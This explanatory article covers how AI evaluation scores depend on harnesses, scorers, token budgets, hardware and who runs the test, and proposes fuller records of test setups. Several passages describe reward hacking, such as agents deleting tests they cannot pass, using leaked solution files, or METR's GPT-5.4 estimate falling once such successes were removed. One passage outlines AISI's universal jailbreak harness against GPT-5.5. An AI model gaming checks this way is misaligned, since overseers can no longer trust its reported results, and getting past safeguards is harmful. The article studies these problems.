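# Reporting AI evaluation results: test setups, sources of scores and unfinished measurements

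## What an evaluation result is and who reports it

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system some input, such as a maths problem or a piece of broken software to repair, and applies a rule to the output to measure how well the system did. AI developers publish evaluation results when they release a model. Buyers use the results to choose between products, researchers use them to track progress, and regulators have begun to rely on them. For example, the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that could pose systemic risks. Few of these readers run their own tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a system commonly rely on published results, partly because reading them takes no computing power.

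Readers usually get a model's name, a test's name and a number. The number depends on a series of decisions, and a different choice in almost any of them could have changed it.

Authors use different vocabulary. Here, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test AI systems, and an evaluation is the wider activity of testing. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself and warns that others do not. The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

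### From a task to a headline number

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, publishes how it produces its scores. A simple example is AIME 2025, a test it has since retired. The test consists of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still gives the prompt, the marking method and the number of attempts.

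Someone first has to choose the tasks. AIME problems suit automatic marking because every answer is a whole number below 1,000, and nobody disputes the official answers. The answers or outcomes that a tester treats as correct are the *ground truth*, which can be less reliable when it comes from other sources. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including human annotators, who disagree with one another, and strong models that write the reference answers, which risks circularity. AIME problems are also public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find the answers online during the test. The resulting inflation of the score is called *contamination*. The usual defence is *held-out data*, which are test cases that the tester keeps from the developer and out of training data.

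Next, a *harness* presents the tasks. The harness is all the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, control loop, memory, retries and limits. For AIME, it only added an instruction to each problem to work step by step and put the final answer in a box. Even a simple harness has settings. Artificial Analysis generally sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It lets ordinary models write up to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and reasoning models as many as their developers allow. Such limits make up the *budget*, which is the tokens, attempts, time or money a system may use on a task.

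Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompt to make the results comparable. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do would instead try several prompts and keep what works. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. The International Network points out that testing a model with a badly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

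The harness does far more when it runs agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tests, from the agent harness, or *scaffold*, which lets the model act. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. The harness also affects scores on plain question-answering. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* recounts that researchers at Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, traced conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model to different harnesses.

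The model then answers. Each attempt is a *trial*, and its full record, including any tool calls, is the *transcript*. Answers vary from run to run, so Artificial Analysis gave each model every AIME problem ten times, which makes 300 trials.

A *scorer* is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. For AIME it was a script, with the language model Llama 3.3 70B as a backup for answers in an unexpected form. The model followed instructions that OpenAI had written for its own tests, and these contain judgement calls. The model should accept "72 degrees" for "72" but reject 3245/5 for 649, although the two are equal, because only trivial simplifications count.

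Scorers sometimes fail good work and sometimes pass bad work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the scorer marked the attempt as a failure. The opposite error happens in *reward hacking*, when a system gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scorer without doing the intended work. For example, an agent may delete a software test that it cannot pass, or find a solution file left in the test environment.

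Then comes the averaging. If a correct trial counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the AIME score is

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₀₀) / 300

so a single extra right answer adds a third of a percentage point. Other rules turn the same trials into very different numbers. Take an agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials at each task, and suppose that the trials are independent. Its pass@1 is 75%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding all three times (written pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about the 98%. A bank that puts the agent in front of customers should look at the 42%.

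Many headline numbers are a further average, taken across benchmarks. In November 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combined nine benchmarks with fixed weights, so a 10-point gain on a benchmark with a 15% weight raised the index by 1.5 points. Some of the component scores are not percentages. One is a chess-style Elo rating, based largely on comparisons of two models' work. The company subtracts 500 from this rating and divides the result by 2,000 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, so an index score is hard to interpret without its version number.

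### Why model, benchmark and score are too little

Published results usually reduce all this to three items. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) call these a flat triple (model, benchmark, score) and propose replacing it with a path through five levels. Their example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", where MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems.

| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
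|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks with a common subject or ancestry | MATH |
| Composite | A named bundle that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A subcategory within the benchmark | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | accuracy |

The step from family to benchmark matters most here, because GPT-5 attempted only a subset of 500 problems from MATH. The phrase "500 problems from MATH" is still ambiguous, since Vals AI, another testing company, says it drew its own sample of 500. The composite level identifies the bundle that includes the result, but it needs a date because Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500 from its index in August 2025.

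Even the full path omits the model's settings, because its five levels describe only the test. *Evaluation Cards* records those settings separately. On Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page, the 99.4% belongs to "GPT-5 (High)", meaning GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Reuel, Chim and colleagues find three organisations reporting MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% comes from Artificial Analysis, which shows 99.4% on its own site. A different reasoning setting under the same model name would explain the mismatch, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

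An accuracy of 99.4% on 500 problems is exactly 497 correct answers, so it could come from a single pass. An accuracy of 98.9% would be 494.5 correct answers, so that figure must average repeated runs or come from a different number of problems. The ranking matters little, because OpenAI's older model o3 has 99.2% on the same page, one problem in 500 behind GPT-5 (High). MATH-500 was plainly *saturated*, the term testers use for a benchmark that no longer separates the best models.

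### Who publishes results, and what they gain

A result's *provenance* is the record of who produced it, when, with what system and setup, and from which data. A *first-party* result comes from the model's developer, and a *third-party* result comes from someone independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places contracted evaluators between the two as a "second party". Readers cannot always tell which kind of result they are reading. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers sometimes mention outside evaluators in their reports without naming them.

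Developers have the most obvious interest in the results. A *vendor-reported score* is a first-party score from a company that sells the system. A high score on a test of coding or mathematics helps to sell it. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, the company benefits from a low score because it makes the product look safe to release, and a tester can get one by putting little effort into elicitation. Developers also decide which tests to run. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad.

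These remarks come from ten interviews. In the same study, the team also rated 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them third-party, for the detail they gave on social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. On a scale from 0 to 3, the first-party reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party ones 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found its third-party studies by searching for work on each topic, so those studies were bound to contain something on it, while a release report that skipped the topic scored zero. The scale also measures detail, not the quality of the tests. The low average for developers still stands, because it does not depend on the comparison.

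Benchmark authors gain from low scores at launch, because they want other people to use their test and a test on which every model does well is soon useless. The incentives are more complicated for a *vendor-authored benchmark*, which is written or funded by a company whose own systems are tested on it. One example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations about health, with marking schemes by physicians. Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench independently but keeps OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the scorer to match the original. Its scores for OpenAI models therefore come from a third party but depend on a benchmark and a scorer that OpenAI made.

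Independent testers do not sell the models they rank, so they gain no more from a high score for one developer than from a high score for another. But they need attention, and they need access to models, which developers control. They are also businesses with owners. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, a news item on the DeepLearning.AI site, discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. Testers also often depend on developers' models to grade the results. Artificial Analysis states openly that the only judge in its video design test is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is also one of the models being tested.

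Government institutes test models to inform policy and, increasingly, to show others how to test. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that runs models on data they cannot have seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Institutes have no product to sell, but they still have an interest in the results. The International Network says its purpose is to build trust and support "confident adoption" of advanced AI.

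Buyers are the one group with a direct interest in an accurate number, because they bear the consequences of a wrong one. Public tables often lack the number they need. A firm that screens job applications may care most about not missing good candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and these aims need different metrics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method from NIST for organisations that want to build tests around their own needs. A buyer who builds such tests has little reason to publish the results, since competitors would benefit from them too.

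### From model cards to evaluation reports

The documents in which developers publish their scores grew out of proposals from the late 2010s. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about where the data came from and what it was for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly state a trained model's intended uses and limits and break down its performance by demographic group. System cards later extended the idea from the model to the whole product. Developers widely adopted model and system cards but used the other formats much less. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is probably because companies feared revealing that they had trained on data they had no right to use. A *model report* is any document a developer publishes about a model and its tests, under any of these names. Bordes and colleagues object that the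 older formats treat evaluation as one item to fill in. A model card has a place for the score but no structured way to document how the tester obtained it. Proposals to document the evaluation itself are recent, and in early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Readers cannot tell from a bare score how it was produced, who produced it or what other results are missing. Three reporting practices try to address these gaps. The first is to publish the details of the test setup. The source of a score is harder to deal with, because a label such as "first-party" identifies the interest without correcting for it, so the second practice is to check developers' own scores against held-out data that the evaluator labels and runs. The third is to mark unfinished measurements. An evaluation report sets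 out to measure several *axes*, such as coding, cost or safety, and some of the work may still be *pending*, which means planned or under way with no result yet. Unless the publisher marks pending work, readers cannot tell whether an empty cell in a results table means that nobody ran the test, that the run has not finished, or that the developer disliked the result.

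## How the test setup changes the score

The simplest way to measure the effect of a setup is to run one model twice and change only the harness. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, did this on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan the moves. The score compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline.

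ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also applies *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation while preserving what the model needs for the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run on the same semi-private set of games:

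| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

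Headlines compare 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score from each column. At low reasoning effort the gap is more than twice as large, so readers can't convert scores from one harness to the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Raising reasoning effort from none to max adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, partly because the adapter scores have almost no room to rise.

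The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored differently with the two setups. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November announcement, which gives its score as 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The standard score was 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but the adapted score had little room to rise because GPT-6 Astra's was already close to 100%.

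Mixing scores from the two harnesses produces false comparisons. Many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% and 7.8%. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does distinguish the two harnesses.

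### Context, prompts and tools

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness controls which text remains available to it. OpenAI investigated this after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems in the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

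The 25-point gain comes from both changes together. OpenAI also sells the interface that offers these settings and recommends them to customers, so it had a reason to publish a large gain. But ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra also suggest that such settings raise the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, when the harness used compaction.

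Changing the prompt has a smaller effect, but the size of that effect differs between models. Princeton HAL, a university project that tests agents, rates agents from 0 to 1 on how well they withstand changes to the prompt. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 0.69 and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 0.88. HAL also rates robustness to faults and to structural changes, and the prompt rating is the lowest of the three in 11 of its 12 results for Google models. The ratings suggest that a badly worded prompt hurts some models more than others, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee that it affects them equally. The ratings do not show how many points of accuracy a model loses.

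Tools change what a model has to work out in its own reasoning. This effect is not new. Marie (2026) recalls in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the researchers behind the coding agent SWE-agent improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. A recent difference is far larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16%, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for the same model with a command line, text search and file operations. The harness saved every state of the game board to a log, and the model wrote 734 scripts to search the log and test its ideas. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since Strands used 25 games, the size of the public set. Strands also has a commercial interest in making its harness look good. Even so, a difference in games is unlikely to explain most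 of the 70-point gap.

ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra with a similar toolkit and warned against comparing the result with human scores, because its human test-takers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. According to OpenAI's playbook, both performance and cost changed when CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, was run with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the harness.

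Some tools raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs from public software projects, and an agent with internet access or the project's full history may find the published fix. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual after blocking most network access and hiding the history. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1. Cursor treats these losses as a rough measure of leakage and uses them to argue for benchmarks built from private code, including its own CursorBench. It therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but if it had invented the figures, it would probably have given its own model a smaller loss.

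### Retries and repeated runs

A harness may let a model correct a mistake within a trial. The Strands harness, for example, checks whether the model has written its next moves to a file. If it has not, the harness sends a reminder and lets it continue. A stricter harness would count the omission as a failure. One uncorrected mistake can make a model fail a task with dozens of steps, which is why OpenAI says a harness with retries may let a model finish work it never completes in a simpler one.

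Scores also vary when the whole test is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A developer who runs a test several times and publishes the best pass can therefore gain a few points from luck. Even if nobody picked the best pass, a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

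### Why a rising score is a lower bound

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, however close it was to finishing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of token budgets in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the attack needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, only money for the extra tokens.

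Performance grew log-linearly, which means roughly

S(B) = a + b · log₁₀(B)

where S is performance and B the budget. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount, b. The first increase is cheap and the later ones are very expensive, so a tester can easily stop for financial reasons while the curve is still climbing.

A score taken at that point is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a larger budget only moves the cut-off, the agent still solves every task it solved before and may finish some others, so S(B) can only stay level or rise. If S(B) was still rising at the largest budget tested, the model's limit is above the reported score. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for that harness, since a model that keeps losing track of its work may stop improving long before it reaches the limit of its ability. The model's true ability may be below the score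 if some successes come from reward hacking or leaked answers.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that larger token budgets also raised scores on some benchmarks outside the cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gain was about 22%, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets no useful feedback.

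When the token budget is low, agents fail the hardest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model solved one of its cyber ranges, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget has a large effect on the *time horizon*, a popular measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability. At an 80% success rate on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year,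 the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten the horizon's doubling time by more than a third.

Token limits are also a poor guide to whether an ability is affordable. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, a success costs $1,000 on average. An attacker might gladly pay that for a working break-in, even though a 5% success rate looks low in a table.

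### Hardware and time limits

The computing resources available to an agent that writes and runs software can decide whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent carries out through a command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources (p < 0.01). The top models on leaderboards for such tests are often only a few points apart, so a larger machine could change their order.

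ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises how scores changed across the six resource configurations that Anthropic tried. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. Spurious failures are a measurement error that testers should remove. The newly solved tasks are harder to classify, because a programmer with a better computer can also do more, and no particular machine is the correct one.

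The effect of a time limit also depends on hardware, since an agent gets less done in an hour on a slow machine. Terminal-Bench recalibrated time, processor and memory limits together for version 4.0, following Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that left the results unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output limit, which come from the model and its token budget rather than the machine.

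### Scorers and faulty tasks

The scorer can change a result after the model has finished. METR, a research organisation that estimates time horizons for software work, first put GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. OpenAI's playbook reports that without those successes, the estimate for the same work fell to about 6 hours.

Correcting faulty tasks usually raises scores, since a faulty task tends to fail good answers. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as instructions that demanded too much and checks that tested too little. Their repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The order of the agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), so the faulty benchmark had ranked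 the agents fairly well even though it understated how often they succeed.

The gap between models' scores can change even when their ranking does not. Princeton HAL lists results for the original and a cleaned version of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original version and 71.8% on the cleaned one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 47.2% and 59.0%. Pro's lead grows from 5.6 points to 12.8.

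A scorer can also be strict without being wrong. In its GDP.pdf test, which asks questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion on a marking scheme. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten would get 90% under partial credit but gets 0 here. On another test, which covers office automation, an agent that breaks a stated guardrail gets nothing for the task, even if it finished the job. Both rules suit customers who cannot use nearly correct work, but the resulting scores are hardly comparable with those from tests that give partial credit.

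### Three kinds of claim

Testers have many settings to choose from. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, bases the choice on the claim the test is meant to support.

| Claim | Setup it needs | Risk with a different setup |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would employ | The test misses abilities that the model has |
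| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The difference comes from the setup |
| Safeguard robustness: protections hold against a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's means, including any custom harness | The protections have resisted only weaker attacks |

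In ARC Prize's results, the Standard harness score of 62.7% is useful for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do with the features made for it. The Provider Adapter score of 99.9% measures that, but it is a poor basis for comparing models unless the others also had their own developers' features.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks around a model, and testing them calls for an attacker's harness. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many requests. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Typing malicious requests one at a time would have supported a much narrower claim about the safeguards. OpenAI also warns that a test exaggerates the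 danger if it gives the attacker an unrealistically large budget.

Strong elicitation raises the scores of OpenAI's models on tests of cyberattacks as well as tests of useful skills, so the advice to use it is not simply self-serving. The scheme leaves out an important group of tests, those for whether a model tends to misbehave. OpenAI says it has not settled how outsiders should run these tests, since a harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

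### Is a shared harness fair?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 started a public argument about shared harnesses. In July 2026 it scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then published its own score of 38.3%, and The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores are not a fair comparison, because OpenAI's came from the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% even with the official harness, and Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's official results. Opus 5 also had no comparable tuning.

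OpenAI's complaint about the original score was stronger. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its products work that way, so discarding the reasoning tested the model under conditions few users would encounter. According to The Decoder, the main point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models ran under different conditions even though the harness used the same code for both.

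ARC Prize argued that a simple, uniform interface makes the comparison fair, and it believes that a future AI with general, human-level ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Its co-founder François Chollet nevertheless accepted part of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

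Other testers have practical reasons to keep the setup fixed. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of scaffolds for all the estimates it reports together. When it moved to new testing software and expanded its tasks, it retested models so that a change in the setup would not look like progress. AISI deliberately used a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its earlier estimates of cyber time horizons, because without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. This setup underestimated every model, and AISI's later results show that it underestimated newer models more, so applying the same limit to every model can still bias a comparison.

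If outsiders can raise Opus 5's score from 30% to nearly 100% by tailoring the harness, a comparison of tailored systems partly measures who has the best engineers and the most time. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and agent. It notes that some agents set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot see or correct. Two results for the same model may therefore differ in a setting that nobody recorded.

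As a compromise, OpenAI proposes comparing systems with a fixed set of standard harnesses, chosen beforehand, that gets reasonably good performance from every system. For coding, it suggests its own Codex, whose code is public. But OpenAI also says that commercial developers optimise their harnesses for the features and quirks of their own models, so a rival tested in Codex could make the same complaint OpenAI made about ARC Prize. A set that included harnesses from several developers would be fairer, though more expensive to run.

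ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses. Readers who want to compare models can start with the standard score, then check whether the ranking stays the same when each model runs with its developer's settings. If the ranking reverses, the results don't show that either model is better in general. When a test measures a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because attackers can choose their own harness.

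## What a record of the test setup should contain

Readers can compare scores from different harnesses only if the testers wrote down how they ran each test. Those details are often scattered across papers, log files and code repositories, if anyone published them at all. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that keeps the details and the score in one record.

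The table below combines fields from that format with details OpenAI asks for in its playbook, and adds a hash for the test environment. The entries are fictional. A testing company called Northgate ran a model, Heron 2, on PatchYard, a benchmark of software bugs to repair. Heron 2 succeeded in 244 of 400 attempts, and Northgate published a score of 61%.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 | Question it answers |
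|---|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | heron-2-2026-09-14, high effort, through the developer's own service | Which system got this score? |
| Benchmark version and subset | PatchYard 1.3, the 80 Python tasks | Did two systems face the same tasks? |
| Harness name, version and commit | OpenLoop 4.2, commit 7c1e09b | What software ran the model? |
| Container image | Hash beginning 5b8fe21a | Did the agents start with the same files and programs? |
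| Prompts | Full text in a linked file | What did the tester tell the model to do? |
| Tools | Command line and file editor, no internet | What could the agent do, and could it look up the answer? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, no fixed seed | How much did chance affect the output? |
| Budget | 2 million tokens, 60 minutes, 4 processors and 8 GB of memory per attempt | When would the agent have run out of resources? |
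| Attempts per task | 5, with the average as the score | Is this a typical result or the best of several? |
| Scorer and its version | PatchYard's software tests, version 1.3.2, no partial credit | What counted as a success? |
| Date | 6–8 October 2026 | Could the model or the web have changed since? |
| Cost | $1,220 in total | How much would a user pay for this performance? |
| Who ran it | Northgate; Heron's developer paid and reviewed the report before publication | Who had an interest in the result? |
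| Raw transcripts | All attempts, available to researchers on request | Can someone else check the scoring? |

### Why the details matter

An exact version matters most for hosted models, because a company can change the model without changing its name. One of the conversion programs in the Every Eval Ever project therefore replaces a general name such as gpt-4o-mini with the dated name, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, when the test log contains the dated one. Batzner and colleagues also want to know which company or program served the model, since the same model can give different results on different services.

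Benchmarks also change as their developers repair faulty tasks. Under its *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the public collection Inspect Evals gives each test its own version number and logs the changes. A version number may still leave the set of tasks unclear. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 described earlier counted 89 tasks, while Batzner and colleagues say the public leaderboard for the same version covers 87. A list of task identifiers would show which two are missing, or whether one of the counts is wrong.

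The *commit* identifies the exact state of the harness's code. Testers often change code between numbered releases, so the version alone may not be enough. The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind Every Eval Ever, asks for both in the checklist in its *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, with a link to the code or configuration. It also asks for the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. A seed makes a run easier to repeat but does not guarantee identical output, particularly from a hosted model.

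A container image is a packaged copy of the files and programs that an agent works with. People usually refer to an image by a label such as "patchyard:latest", but the image's owner can later move that label to a different image. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. If two testers report the same image hash, their agents started with the same files. The hash does not cover the machine's speed or memory, so those belong in the budget field.

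Systems with the same accuracy can differ in cost and speed. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected from CocoaBench, an agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds. Tasks cost about $0.70 each and took 378 seconds on average with Codex, compared with about $1.00 and 502 seconds with OpenClaw.

The scorer field should contain the formula as well as the name of the metric. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Its formula is

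perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, Batzner and colleagues get 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the model's predictions are identical. When a model does the scoring, the record also needs that model's version and its instructions.

The record should give more than the name of whoever ran the test. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A reader would learn neither fact from the label "third party". *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the evaluators' expertise and background, how they got the job, who paid them and what access they had to the model.

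Transcripts let outsiders check the score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, and compared each answer with the official one. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from Pythia-6.9B were blank, so they scored zero. The new run produced text and low but nonzero scores. Outsiders could find this fault because HELM had published the answers. They could not always find the cause of a mismatch, since some records lacked details of how the model was served.

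### The Every Eval Ever format

An Every Eval Ever record is a JSON file, a text format that both people and programs can read. Its main blocks cover the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual answers, including an agent's tool calls. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever*, a guide for contributors, shows how to enter an agent's tools and limits. For Heron 2, part of the entry would look like this:

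```
"generation_args": {
  "agentic_eval_config": {
    "available_tools": [{"name": "bash"}, {"name": "edit_file"}]
  },
  "eval_limits": {"time_limit": 3600, "token_limit": 2000000},
  "sandbox": {"type": "docker", "config": "compose.yaml"}
}
```

The last line identifies Docker, a common program for running containers, and a configuration file. It has no separate place for the image hash, so Northgate would have to add the hash as an extra detail.

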